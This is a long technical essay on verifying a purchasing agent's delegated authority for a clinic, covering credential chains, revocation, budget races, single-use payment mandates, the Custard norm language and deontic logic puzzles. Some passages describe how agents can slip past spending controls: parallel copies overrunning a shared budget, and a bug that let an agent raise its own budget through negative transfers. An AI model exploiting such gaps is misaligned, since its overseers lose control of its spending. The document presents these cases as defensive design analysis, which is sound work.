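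Designers have to decide how a verifier should handle a link that grants more authority than the one before it. Suppose the manager had allowed the agent to delegate, and the agent had given the helper a limit of €1,500. A verifier that applied the narrowing rule literally would reject the whole chain. *Provable Authority* instead takes the intersection of all the constraints, which would let the helper order up to €1,000. This tolerates a clerical error that a rejection would have brought to someone's attention.

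Suppose the office manager leaves in mid-January and the clinic revokes her grant. The agent's own credential still has a valid signature and a future expiry date, and nobody has revoked it. But the supplier can no longer derive that the credential carries the clinic's authority. A supplier that checks the status of only the last grant will miss this and accept the order. Orders from the first week of January keep their authority, since the manager's grant was valid then. The clinic can avoid the interruption by issuing the agent's credential itself, as it does in the worked case.

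Otsuka and colleagues reported in April that OAuth handles a single delegation well but that no deployed standard covers verifying longer chains. Suppliers can't yet buy a standard product to do this, and two organisations that want to use longer chains must first agree on a format.

### Out-of-date revocation data

A supplier that asks the clinic about every order gets the latest answer, but it cannot sell anything while the clinic's server is down. It can instead keep a signed copy of the status record and refresh it from time to time. *Provable Authority* gives a rule for when such a copy is fresh enough:

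current time − time of the status record ≤ the smaller of two limits

One limit depends on how risky the transaction is and the other on the organisation's policy. Suppose the smaller limit is an hour and the supplier's copy dates from 09:00. At 09:10 the clinic discovers that someone has stolen the agent's key, and revokes the credential. When the thief places an order at 09:50, the copy is 50 minutes old, so the supplier accepts the order. With a limit of 30 minutes, the supplier's software would have fetched a new record and refused the order.

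The limit therefore sets how long a thief can keep ordering after a revocation. *Provable Authority* suggests the longest limits for small, reversible payments to known payees, and a live check for new payees, large amounts and irreversible payments. Even a live answer can go out of date before the payment, although the interval is much shorter.

Live checks can also show the issuer whom the holder does business with. The clinic learns little from a question about its own agent's order. But the agent may also carry a certificate from a data-protection auditor, and if every supplier asks the auditor whether it is valid, the auditor can compile a list of the clinic's suppliers. Sporny and colleagues advise issuers against a separate revocation list for each credential, because any request for the list would identify the holder. *Provable Authority* points to a W3C standard, Bitstring Status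 List, that puts the status of many credentials in one file. A supplier downloads the whole file and looks up the relevant entry itself, so the auditor can't tell which credential prompted the download. A supplier that keeps the file for longer reveals less about when it does business, but relies on older data.

An issuer could avoid the need for revocation by issuing credentials that expire after a few hours and renewing them automatically. Sporny and colleagues object that the renewals reveal a pattern of use. This hardly matters for the clinic, which runs the agent and can already see what it does. A longer life and a shared status file suit the auditor's certificate better.

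All these checks assume that nobody can forge the clinic's signature. Sporny and colleagues warn that new attacks eventually break cryptographic methods. If the algorithm behind the clinic's signature failed, an attacker could forge a credential with any dates they liked, so expiry would give no protection and verifiers would have to stop accepting the old algorithm. They therefore advise building systems that can replace both algorithms and credentials. The clinic can easily reissue a three-month credential. Signed records that it keeps for years as evidence are harder to protect, because someone must add a timestamp or a second signature under a newer algorithm while the old signature can still be trusted.

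### The monthly limit

Suppose the agent has already spent €2,000 of its €3,000 monthly limit, and two copies of it are working in parallel. One is about to order €900 of boxes, and the other €400 of gloves from a different supplier. The first copy reads the total, adds €900 and gets €2,900, which is within the limit. Before it records the order, the second copy reads the same €2,000, adds €400 and gets €2,400. Both orders go ahead, and the month's total is €3,300. Both suppliers could run all six checks correctly without detecting the overspend.

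Comparing and recording in one indivisible step fixes this, because no other request can read the total in between. If the €900 request is processed first, the remaining allowance falls to €100 and the €400 request fails; in the opposite order, the €900 request fails. The limit holds either way, although the clinic may not get the order it needed more.

*Provable Authority*, which five executives of the company ChainIT wrote, puts this step in the middle of a longer procedure. Applied to the clinic, it would run roughly as follows:

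1. The agent proposes the €900 transaction. Software puts the payer, payee, amount, currency and other details into a fixed format and computes a hash of the result.
2. A rules engine checks the proposal against the clinic's record of the agent's authority, current evidence and revocation data.
3. A reservation ledger, which handles competing requests one at a time, sets aside €900 of the remaining €1,000.
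4. If the transaction is beyond what the agent may do alone, a person with authority of their own approves that exact hash, and the rules engine runs again.
5. The system issues a credential for this hash and this reservation. It works once and lasts for seconds or minutes.
6. The software that connects to the bank recomputes the hash from the actual payment instruction. If it matches, the software uses up the credential and submits the payment.

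The paper reports no measurements and no tests against attackers. It offers only an example of an invented company whose agent submits two $4,000 payments with $5,000 left, one of which succeeds. The remaining risks it lists include a hijacked agent that can still use its key and a break-in at ChainIT. The clinic would also have to reserve the money when the agent places an order, since its limit counts the price at that point and payment comes days later. The ledger protects the limit only if all of the agent's orders have to go through it.

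Better evidence for the central step comes from work on what agents spend on language-model calls. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed budget overruns by agents from public reports on 21 software projects. Eleven involved a race between agents sharing a budget. When Khan reproduced the race, total spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Each of three safeguards, including an ordinary counter with a lock, kept spending within the cap in all 30 runs. The catalogue can't show how common the problem is, because Khan searched for failures, but the experiment leaves little doubt that the race causes overruns and that the safeguards prevent them.

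Single use solves a different problem, the repetition of one approved payment. In February 2026, Lan, Kaul and colleagues argued in an eBay study, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, that AP2 did not require verifiers to make sure that each mandate worked only once. An agent that retried after a lost connection could then pay twice. Their verifier records a one-time number from each mandate in an indivisible step and rejects any repeat. It also compares a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action with the one in the mandate, which prevents the mandate from being used elsewhere. In a simulation, it blocked every attack and added an average delay of about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second. A comparison verifier that checked only signatures and expiry blocked none, since it could not recognise a repeat. *Beyond the Mandate*, an August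 2026 security analysis of AP2, also lists single use as a requirement. None of this would have stopped the clinic's two orders, because each would have had its own mandate.

A reservation also needs a rule for when the outcome is unknown. If the connection drops just after the agent sends the €900 order, the supplier may or may not have received it. *Provable Authority* requires the software to find out, using the transaction's reference number, before it retries. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for language-model agents, charges the full reserved amount if it can't get a better figure, and releases the reservation only if the operation certainly never started. Under that rule, the agent would have €100 left until someone confirmed that the order had failed. This is inconvenient, but releasing the €900 too early could let the agent exceed its limit.

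The suppliers still can't see the total. The clinic could send each of them a signed confirmation that its ledger has reserved the money. It could also divide the allowance in advance, as *Concordat* (2026) does when one language-model agent hands work to another. The second agent receives a budget, and the first loses the same amount. With €2,000 a month for the boxes supplier and €1,000 for the gloves supplier, each could keep its own count without a shared ledger. The drawback is that one supplier's share can be too small for an order while the other's still has money. If €100 remained for boxes and €700 for gloves, a €400 order for boxes would fail although the clinic had €800 left.

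Splitting a budget also requires checks for invalid inputs. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount to another agent. The next version fixed this, and a clinic that builds its own ledger should test how it handles a request to reserve −€500.

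## Writing a norm: when it binds and what conforms to it

Once the supplier accepts the order, the contract binds both parties. One of its terms is "payment within 5 days of acceptance". A person reading this assumes that the clinic pays the supplier and that nothing is due if the clinic rejects the boxes, but a program can use these details only if someone has written them down.

### The parts of a norm

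The payment norm has six parts. The first two are the clinic, which owes the payment, and the supplier, which is owed it. The binding condition is that the clinic has accepted the boxes, and the conformance condition is that it pays. The deadline is the end of the fifth day after acceptance. The last part is expiry, which should end the norm if the clinic doesn't accept the boxes in time. Otherwise, a program will keep waiting for an acceptance that never comes.

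Researchers have divided norms into parts in different ways. *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments* (Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues, 2008) gives each contract clause a type (obligation or permission), an activation condition, a norm condition, an expiration condition and a target (the party the clause affects). A norm comes into force when its activation condition becomes true and stays in force until its expiration condition becomes true, even if the activation condition stops being true before then. The target violates an obligation whenever the norm condition is false while the obligation is in force. In the paper's example, a garage called Bob Repairs has seven days to repair a car. The norm comes into force when the car arrives and expires when the car is repaired. The norm condition is true as long as the seven days have not run out or the car has been repaired.

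Singh wrote *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013) for a project in which research institutions share ocean instruments. In it, a norm has a subject, an object, a context, an antecedent and a consequent. For example, a researcher who borrows an instrument commits to returning it within an hour of a request. The researcher is the subject, the owner is the object, and the organisation through which they share the instrument is the context. The request is the antecedent and the return is the consequent.

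| Part | Clinic's payment norm | Oren and colleagues | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes | The clinic | Target | Subject |
| To whom | The supplier | No place for it | Object |
| Binding condition | Acceptance | Activation condition | Antecedent |
| Conformance condition | Payment | Norm condition | Consequent |
| Deadline | 5 days after acceptance | Inside the norm condition | Inside the consequent |
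| Expiry | No acceptance within 2 days of delivery | Expiration condition, which also covers payment | Timeout, or a party ends the norm |

The gap in the second row means that a program given only the target can find out that the clinic hasn't paid, but not who may complain about it or waive the debt. In Singh's account, the party that is owed something can release the other party or assign the claim to someone else, while the party that owes it can try to cancel but risks a violation. A template in Legalese's *Module A2*, training material for the contract language L4, has the same gap. It names the party that must act, the action, the deadline and the two outcomes (fulfilled or breach), but not the party owed the action.

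A binding condition can be an event or a state of affairs. *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms*, by Roshankish and Fornara, uses a traffic rule from Milan, under which anyone who drives into the restricted zone during the day must pay €5 by midnight. Nobody can undo an event, so a driver who leaves the zone after a minute still owes the money. A program can compute the deadline from the time of entry. A state of affairs can end, and the duty to leave a building because of a fire risk normally ends when the risk does. The payment norm should therefore depend on the event of acceptance. If it applied only while the clinic had the boxes in stock, the clinic could end its debt by using them up.

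Some conditions could go either in the rule for when a norm binds or in the description of the act it regulates. Roshankish and Fornara discuss a ban on littering within a certain distance of a bin. If being near a bin is the binding condition, a program has to recompute who is bound as people walk about, but an agent can find out in advance that the ban applies to it. If nearness is part of the description of the forbidden act, the program only has to check it when somebody litters, which takes less computation and is good enough for someone who only wants to find violations.

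### Four types of norm

An *obligation*, which the literature often calls a commitment, requires a party to bring something about. A *prohibition* forbids a party from doing something. An *authorisation* lets a party use a resource, such as a set of records. A *power* lets a party create, change or cancel norms by declaration.

*Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016) presents a language for writing norms of these four types and computing their states from records. Its example is an online service that stores patients' health data. A public authority gives patients the power to consent to a disclosure and to revoke their consent. If a patient consents to a disclosure to a health coach, the service is obliged to authorise the coach within a day. The coach can then request data, which the service makes available between one and ten days later. The coach is prohibited from forwarding the data to anyone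 else.

"May" is harder to encode than "must". The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld described legal relations from both ends, so that whatever one party has, the other party has a matching position. *Hohfeld on Rights* lists four such pairs:

| One party has a | The other has a | In the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Duty | The clinic has a right to delivery by day 10, and the supplier has a duty to deliver |
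| Privilege | No-right | The clinic may buy its gloves elsewhere, and the supplier has no right to object |
| Power | Liability | The clinic can reject the boxes, and the supplier then loses its claim to the price |
| Immunity | Disability | The clinic is safe from a price rise, because the supplier cannot change the price alone |

Suppose the contract added that "the clinic may inspect the boxes at the supplier's warehouse". If this is a privilege, the clinic does nothing wrong by going in, but the supplier can keep the door locked. If it is a right, locking the door is a breach. In *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) give a similar example, a rule that customers may return a product within 30 days. They note that the rule can equally be described as the seller's obligation to take the product back, which ends after 30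 days. A contract's author can tell which kind of "may" it contains by asking whether blocking the other party would be a breach. If so, the safest encoding is an obligation on the party that could block the other.

Three works that Singh wrote or co-wrote differ on who can violate an authorisation. In the 2013 account, the authorised party violates it by acting outside the conditions, for instance by using an instrument at ten when the owner had allowed it from seven to nine. In *KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017), the party that gave the authorisation violates it by blocking access, as when a hospital keeps a physician out of records although the patient has consented. In Custard, nobody can violate an authorisation, because Chopra and Singh assume that access-control software lets in everyone who is authorised. That assumption is reasonable for a service that controls its own database,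 but poor for a clinic that depends on another company's servers.

Powers and authorisations are also easy to confuse. Singh describes a system administrator who has the power to admit members by creating accounts, but may not do so without approval from the membership department. If the administrator creates an account without approval, the account still exists, though the organisation can later revoke it and punish the administrator.

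The clinic has to decide whether each of its spending limits restricts the agent's power or is only a prohibition. When the agent places an order, it creates norms between the clinic and the supplier, so the `order` action in the credential grants a power. If the €1,000 limit restricts that power, an order for €1,500 creates no contract. If the limit is only a prohibition, the contract stands, and the clinic has to take the matter up with whoever runs its agent. Restricting the power suits the limit per order, which the supplier can read in the credential, but a prohibition suits the monthly limit better because the supplier cannot see the monthly total.

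### Life cycles in Custard

A Custard specification describes a norm in general terms, and every order creates an instance of it. Chopra and Singh define five events in the life of an instance. It is *created* when, for example, the clinic places an order. It is *detached* when its binding condition occurs, which means that it is now in force. It has *expired* if the binding condition can no longer occur. These three events work the same way for all four types. The other two, *discharged* and *violated*, differ:

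| Type | Who answers for it | Discharged when | Violated when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The party that must act | The required act occurs in time | The norm is in force and the act can no longer occur in time |
| Prohibition | The party that must not act | The norm is in force and its period ends without the forbidden act | The norm is in force and the forbidden act occurs |
| Authorisation | The party that gives access | The authorised party gets access as agreed | Never, by convention |
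| Power | The party that gives the power | The holder uses the power | Never, by convention |

If the time for an act runs out before the act is done, an obligation to do it is violated, but a prohibition on it is discharged. A program that handles both types with the same code without swapping the outcomes will get every prohibition wrong.

Chopra and Singh say that nobody can violate a power because a declaration under the right conditions is enough to exercise it. If the health service ignores a patient's consent, the patient has still exercised the power, but the service has violated its separate obligation to authorise the coach.

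### The clinic's norms, day by day

In Custard, the clinic's delivery, payment and data-sharing norms look roughly like this:

```
schema
  Ordered(clinicID, supplierID, orderID, boxes, price)
    key orderID time t
  Delivered(supplierID, clinicID, orderID)
    key orderID time t
  Accepted(clinicID, supplierID, orderID)
    key orderID time t
  Paid(clinicID, supplierID, orderID, amount)
    key orderID time t
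  PassedOn(supplierID, otherID, passID, orderID)
    key passID time t

commitment Delivery supplierID to clinicID
  create Ordered
  discharge Delivered[, Ordered + 11]

commitment Payment clinicID to supplierID
  create Ordered
  detach Accepted[, Delivered + 3]
  discharge Paid[, Accepted + 6]

prohibition OrderData supplierID by clinicID
  create Ordered
  violate PassedOn
```

The schema describes the event log as a set of tables, each with a time and a key that identifies a row. The shared `orderID` lets a program match a delivery to its order. The delivery norm and the data norm have no `detach` line because they bind as soon as the order exists. The listing doesn't check the payment amount, which depends on how late the goods were.

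The numbers in the square brackets look off by a day. The contract says day 10, two days and five days, but Custard's time intervals include their start and exclude their end, so with `Ordered + 10`, a delivery on day 10 would be late. *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (Singh, 2025), a set of course slides, gives an example in which a buyer pays for figs and pears on 2 June and the seller has four days to ship them but ships only the figs. The slides date the violation to 7 June, but the definitions in the Custard paper would put it on 6 June. Two companies that read the deadline in these two ways would disagree about whether a parcel sent on 6 June was late.

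The time of day can also cause problems, because Custard's compiled queries add whole days to a timestamp. If the clinic ordered at 15:00, the supplier would have until 15:00 on day 11. For norms that count in days, the log should store dates without times.

With dates only, the worked case gives these states:

| Day | New in the log | Delivery | Payment | Order data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Order | Binding, open | Created, not yet binding | Binding, open |
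| 1–10 | | Binding, open | Not yet binding | Binding, open |
| 11 | | Violated | Not yet binding | Binding, open |
| 12 | Delivery | Violated | Not yet binding | Binding, open |
| 13 | Acceptance | Violated | Binding, open | Binding, open |
| 14–18 | | Violated | Binding, open | Binding, open |
| 19 | Payment of €864 | Violated | Violated | Binding, open |

Both changes to "violated" happen because a day has passed, without any new entry in the log. The supplier missed its deadline by two days and the clinic by one.

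### When nobody has violated the norm

A report that lists no violations can mean several things. The payment norm could be in any of these states, depending on the log:

| What the log contains | State of the payment norm |
|---|---|
| No order | It never bound anyone, because no instance exists |
| Delivery on day 12, no acceptance yet, and today is day 13 | Open, but not yet binding |
| Delivery on day 12 and no acceptance by the end of day 14 | Expired on day 15 |
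| Acceptance on day 13, no payment yet, and today is day 16 | Open and binding |
| Acceptance on day 13 and payment on day 16 | Satisfied |
| Acceptance on day 13 and no payment by the end of day 18 | Violated on day 19 |

Only the last row is a violation, and the row above it is the only one in which the clinic paid on time. If the supplier rated its customers by the share of payment norms they hadn't violated, a customer who rejected every delivery would score as well as one who always paid promptly.

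The word "expired" can cause confusion when two systems exchange data, because its definition varies. In Custard, an expired norm never came into force and no longer can. For Oren and colleagues, a norm expires whenever it stops applying, including when the clinic has just paid.

The expired row also shows a loophole in the listing. A clinic that kept the boxes and said nothing would break its duty to accept or reject them within two days, but would never owe the price.

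### How Custard computes the states

Custard's compiler reads the schema and the norms and produces queries in SQL, the standard language for questioning databases. It writes one query for each event in a norm's life cycle. The query for late deliveries could look like this if a person wrote it:

```
SELECT o.orderID, o.t + INTERVAL 11 DAY AS violatedAt
FROM Ordered o
WHERE o.t + INTERVAL 11 DAY < NOW()
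  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT * FROM Delivered d
    WHERE d.orderID = o.orderID
      AND d.t < o.t + INTERVAL 11 DAY);
```

This query finds the orders whose deadline has passed and leaves out those delivered before it. The compiler's queries are much longer. The one for discharged authorisations in the health example has 65 lines, according to Singh's slides. For a seller's discount offer, the query for violations has 413 lines, and all five queries together have 1,060.

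Chopra and Singh conclude that writing such queries by hand would be practically impossible. The line counts exaggerate the difficulty, because generated code is longer than handwritten code, and Chopra and Singh concede that their compiler's simplest query could be shorter. Consistency is the better reason to use a compiler. The compiler generates all of a norm's queries from one short text, so a programmer can't correct the deadline in the query for violations and forget to correct it in the query for discharges.

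They also prove two properties of the language. *Stability* means that once a query has returned an event, it will go on returning it as the log grows. In symbols, if a log M contains everything in an earlier log L, then for any expression X,

X in L ⊆ X in M

where X is the set of results for X. This is obvious for a delivery but not for the absence of one. A program that asked on day 5 whether the supplier had failed to deliver by day 10 might find no delivery and answer yes, and a delivery on day 8 would then prove it wrong. Custard avoids this by dating the failure to the end of the period, so on day 5 the query returns nothing.

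Totals raise a similar problem. If the agent's spending passes the clinic's €3,000 monthly limit on the 20th, a refund on the 25th could bring it back under. Custard also dates a total to the end of its period. A Custard norm for this limit would therefore report an overspend only after the month ended, which is fine for an audit but too late to stop the agent.

The proof of stability assumes that the log is complete up to the deadline. Suppose the supplier delivers on day 9, but the entry reaches the log on day 12. The query reports a violation on day 11 but not on day 12. The parties can't prevent every late entry, but they can explain why the result changed if they record both when each event happened and when someone entered it.

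The other property, *safety*, means that a query on a finite log returns a finite answer. A query for everything that the supplier has not delivered would have an infinite answer, since it would include orders that nobody ever placed. Custard's grammar rules out such queries by requiring an expression to the left of the `except` operator, as in "orders except those with a delivery", so the search starts from rows that exist.

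Because of stability, the clinic's late payment will always appear among the created and detached norms as well as the violated ones. To find the debts still open, a program has to take the norms in force and subtract those discharged or violated. Chopra and Singh's compiler evaluates every query for the present moment, although they planned to add past dates and hypothetical events. Settling a dispute about day 12 requires the state on that day. Each result has a date, so a program can get that state by discarding results dated after day 12, provided that the log has no late entries.

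### Once by a deadline, or throughout a period

Governatori and colleagues distinguish two kinds of obligation that mention a period of time. Under an achievement obligation, such as paying an invoice within 30 days, a party has to do something at least once before the deadline. Under a maintenance obligation, such as keeping a bank balance positive for 30 days after opening the account, a condition has to hold throughout the period. A customer with a negative balance on day 12 has violated the obligation, even if the balance is positive again on day 13.

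The two kinds of obligation need different evidence. One receipt is enough to show that the clinic paid, but the bank needs a complete record of the 30 days to show that a balance stayed positive. The ban on passing on order data is also a maintenance obligation, so no single log entry can show that the supplier complied.

The clinic's contract also gives that prohibition no end date, so Custard can report that the supplier violated it but never that the supplier discharged it. With `violate PassedOn[, Ordered + 366]`, the prohibition would end after a year, and the supplier could then close its file.

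A deadline alone also doesn't settle whether the obligation continues after the deadline is missed. A customer who misses the date on an invoice still has to pay, but a baker who misses the wedding no longer has to deliver the cake, because nobody wants it by then. Governatori and colleagues combine this difference with three others: achievement or maintenance, obligation or permission, and whether there is an explicit penalty. They find that nine of the sixteen combinations make sense. For an invoice, they use three rules. The first starts the obligation when the customer receives the invoice, and the second ends it after payment. The third reports a violation if the obligation is still in force on day 31, but doesn't end the obligation.

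Delivery and payment in the clinic's contract both resemble the invoice. The price cut for late goods implies that the clinic still wants them after day 10. But the cut stops growing after five days, and without an expiry date it is unclear whether the supplier must still deliver on day 60.

In Custard, the supplier's violation on day 11 is permanent, and the contract needs a further norm, a secondary duty, to require the supplier to deliver anyway. But in the 2008 account of Oren and colleagues, a violation can end. In their example, Bob Repairs misses the seven-day deadline, pays a fine and then repairs the car, after which the original norm is fulfilled. Under their definitions, the payment norm in the clinic's log would be violated at the start of day 19 and fulfilled later that day.

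They chose this because a contract can then set a penalty according to how long a violation lasts, which fits a price cut of 2% a day. The drawback is that the latest state shows only that the clinic paid and the supplier delivered. The earlier states remain in the model, but a program has to search them. It also has to compute a state when each deadline passes. A program that computed states only when a new entry arrived would go straight from the acceptance on day 13 to the payment on day 19 and miss the clinic's violation.

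### What counts as delivery

The log in the worked case records a delivery on day 12. Somebody had to decide that what happened that day counted as a delivery. Suppose a more detailed log showed that a driver left the boxes at the clinic's gate on day 10 and the storeroom scanned them on day 12.

A *counts-as rule* connects physical events like these to the terms in a contract, usually in the form "X counts as Y in context C". The idea is common outside commerce. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) gives the example of children playing football in a meadow, where the meadow counts as the pitch and two trees count as goalposts. Robots can play under the same norms, unchanged, in an arena where other objects serve as the pitch and goalposts.

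The supplier might say that leaving the boxes at the gate counts as delivery, and the clinic might say that only the storeroom's scan does. Assume that they have also closed the loophole about silence, by agreeing that if the clinic doesn't answer, it accepts the boxes on the last day of the two-day period. The same events then lead to these results:

| | The gate counts | The scan counts |
|---|---|---|
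| Delivery | Day 10, in time | Day 12, two days late |
| Price | €900 | €864 |
| Last day to accept or reject | Day 12 | Day 14 |
| Acceptance | Day 12, by silence | Day 13, by the clinic's message |
| Last day to pay | Day 17 | Day 18 |
| Payment of €864 on day 19 | Two days late and €36 short | One day late |

Both parties are late if the scan counts, but if the gate counts, the supplier has met its obligations and all the faults are the clinic's. The parties could agree on every entry in the log and still disagree about which event counts.

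Custard's grammar has no separate construct for counts-as rules. Whoever writes the delivery norm can either name the physical event directly, using `Scanned` in place of `Delivered`, or have another program apply the rule and add the `Delivered` entry to the log. The second option is more work, but it lets the supplier use the same delivery norm for a customer with a loading dock and one with a parcel locker. The contract should then specify which program does this and who runs it, since a driver's app and a storeroom scanner would give different delivery dates.

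Declarations need such rules as well. Singh, following the logicians Jones and Sergot, treats a power as a case of counts-as, in which a message from the right party counts as an act such as admitting a member. The clinic's message on day 13 counts as acceptance only if its sender had the power to accept. The agent's credential allows it only to order and pay. If the agent sent that message, the clinic did not accept on day 13. If the scan counts as delivery, the clinic instead accepted by silence on day 14, so the last day to pay was day 19 and its payment was on time.

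## Handling exceptions, conflicts and duties that follow a breach

The clinic's contract requires the supplier to deliver by day 10 and, if it delivers late, to cut the price by 2% for each day of delay. The price cut is a secondary duty, because the supplier owes it only after missing the deadline. People easily understand a clause like this, but logicians found it hard to formalise. A program that uses the obvious translation into logic will conclude both that the supplier must cut the price and that it must not.

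### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. If p stands for "the supplier delivers by day 10", then O p means that p is obligatory. Writing ¬ for "not", p is forbidden if O ¬p, and permitted if ¬O ¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists three principles for O, in which → means "if … then":

- *Distribution:* O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If a conditional is obligatory and its first half is obligatory, so is its second half.
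- *Consistency:* O p → ¬O ¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- *Necessitation:* if logic alone proves p, then O p.

O p does not imply p, since people break their obligations. In the usual interpretation, some possible worlds are acceptable and others are not. A statement is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world, and permitted if it is true in at least one. The consistency axiom follows from the assumption that there is always at least one acceptable world.

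This definition of permission allows whatever the rules don't forbid, but a verifier checking the clinic's credential refuses anything the clinic hasn't granted. A program that handles both the contract and the credential therefore needs two definitions of permission.

### Chisholm's puzzle with a late delivery

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones, who ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

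The supplier is in the same position. Let d be "the supplier delivers by day 10" and r be "the supplier reduces the price":

1. O d. The supplier must deliver by day 10.
2. O(d → ¬r). It must be that if the supplier delivers by day 10, it charges the full price.
3. ¬d → O r. If the supplier doesn't deliver by day 10, it must reduce the price.
4. ¬d. The supplier doesn't deliver by day 10.

The contradiction takes four more lines:

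5. O d → O ¬r, from line 2 by distribution.
6. O ¬r, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O r, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O ¬r, from line 7 by consistency, which contradicts line 6.

Lines 2 and 3 put the O in different places, so a natural response is to move it. There are four combinations:

| Line 2 | Line 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(d → ¬r) | ¬d → O r | Contradiction |
| O(d → ¬r) | O(¬d → r) | Line 3 follows from line 1 |
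| d → O ¬r | ¬d → O r | Line 2 follows from line 4 |
| d → O ¬r | O(¬d → r) | Both of these redundancies |

The second row fails because d → (¬d → r) is true by logic alone. Necessitation puts an O in front of it, distribution turns that into O d → O(¬d → r), and line 1 then yields O(¬d → r). None of these steps depends on what r means, so the same proof also yields "it must be that if the supplier is late, it doubles the price." The duty to deliver already implies the price-cut clause, so the clause adds nothing to the contract.

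In the third row, line 2 is true only because d is false, and "d → O r" would be true for the same reason. This failure is the mildest of the four, and the encoding is close to what a programmer would write with ordinary if-statements. It also leads to what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls the pragmatic oddity. The supplier now has the duties O d and O r, and standard deontic logic combines them into a single duty to deliver on time and reduce the price, though the contract never requires both.

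Dropping the consistency axiom would make things worse. Under the remaining principles, O ¬r implies O(¬r or q) for any q. Together with O r, that implies O q, so the supplier would have a duty to do everything, including publishing the clinic's order data.

Dates remove some of the difficulty, since the duty to deliver by day 10 and the duty to reduce the price apply at different times. But some secondary duties apply at the same time as the first duty. Suppose the goods must not contain latex, and any that do must be labelled as containing it. Both duties apply to the same box on the same day, so a logic needs another way to distinguish them.

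### Conditional obligation

One repair replaces the combination of O and → with a single two-place operator, which logicians call dyadic obligation. O(r | ¬d) means "given that the supplier is late, it must reduce the price". In an early version, published by Bengt Hansson in 1969, O(r | ¬d) is true if r holds in the best of the worlds where the supplier is late. Worlds with punctual delivery at full price rank highest, followed by those with late delivery and a price cut, then those with late delivery at full price. All four of Chisholm's statements can then be true together, and none follows from the others.

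The drawback is that a program can't derive O r from O(r | ¬d) and ¬d, because the best worlds overall are still the ones where delivery is punctual. A program that reads "delivery on day 12" in the log would have the contract's general rule for late suppliers, but couldn't conclude that this supplier owes a reduction.

Other logicians allow that step but reject the one from O d and O(¬r | d) to O ¬r, since allowing both brings the contradiction back. An example that James Forrester published in 1984 raises a problem for this approach. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If he is in fact going to kill her, it follows that he ought to do so gently, although he could still choose not to kill her.

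The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that allows a duty to be inferred from its condition only once nobody can change the condition. This suits contracts with deadlines. On day 3 the supplier may already intend to be late, but it can still change its mind, so it owes no price reduction. At the start of day 11 the lateness is settled, so the supplier must reduce the price.

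José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a more elaborate version in 2002, with one operator for what ought ideally to happen and another for what ought actually to happen. The supplier ideally ought to deliver on time at full price, and actually ought to reduce the price. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which one should guide action. In a contract, both have fairly clear uses, since an invoicing program needs the actual duty and an auditor looking for breaches needs the ideal one.

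### Input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took a different approach in 2000. Their input/output logic represents a norm as a pair made of a condition and a duty, which is neither true nor false. A set of norms takes in facts and puts out duties. The supplier's norms would be (always, d), (d, ¬r) and (¬d, r).

When the input is ¬d, the first norm outputs d and the third outputs r. Some versions feed duties back in as if they were facts, so d would trigger the second norm and produce ¬r as well. *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) explains that Makinson and van der Torre prevent this by adding a consistency check, which limits the norms used to those compatible with the situation. The check excludes the norm (always, d) because it conflicts with the input ¬d. Nothing then triggers the second norm, so the only output is r, the contract's intended result.

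The check also removes d from the output, so a program has to record separately that the supplier missed its deadline. More broadly, duties exist only as outputs, which makes it hard to put them inside larger statements, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example "it is permissible that it is obligatory that p". Contracts contain such statements whenever they give one party the power to impose a duty on the other, for example by letting the clinic demand a replacement for damaged boxes.

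### Ordered compensations

Governatori and Rotolo add a connective, ⊗, which can be read as "otherwise". The supplier's clause becomes:

```
ordered ⇒ deliverByDay10 ⊗ reducePrice
```

Once the clinic has ordered, the supplier must deliver by day 10. If it doesn't, it must reduce the price. A third duty could follow, such as refunding the difference if the supplier bills the full €900 anyway. A program can build these chains of duties itself. If one norm requires A, and another requires C if ¬A holds, a rule of inference merges them into A ⊗ C.

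Governatori and Rotolo distinguish three outcomes. Delivery by day 10 is *ideal*. Late delivery with a price cut is *sub-ideal*, because the supplier broke the first duty but fulfilled the one that makes up for the breach. Late delivery at full price is *non-ideal*. The merged system contains the chain above and a separate rule that a punctual supplier charges the full price. Chisholm's four statements cause no contradiction here because that rule doesn't apply to a late supplier.

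The connective settles which duty the supplier has, and ordinary arithmetic settles the amount. For a delivery on day 12:

```
days late = 12 − 10 = 2
reduction = €900 × the smaller of (2 × 2%) and 10%
          = €900 × 4% = €36
price     = €900 − €36 = €864
```

The clinic paid the right amount a day late, and the contract provides no remedy for late payment. Its payment norm is a chain with one link, so the late payment is non-ideal. The supplier's delay was longer, but it counts as merely sub-ideal if the supplier accepts €864. These labels depend on which remedies the contract provides, so a minor breach can get the worst label if it has no remedy.

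The duty to deliver even after the deadline needs a second chain, `deliverByDay10 ⊗ deliverLate`. Without it, a supplier that cut the price but never sent the boxes would count as sub-ideal. When two chains start with the same duty, a party that breaks that duty has to fulfil the next link in both chains.

The merging rule has its own weakness, since it treats any duty triggered by a breach as compensation. If the contract said only that a late supplier must email a new delivery date, sending the email would count as compensation for the delay. Some of the theory is also unfinished. Governatori and Rotolo restrict the facts and duties in their tests to simple statements, without "and" or "or", and are unsure what the negation of a chain would mean.

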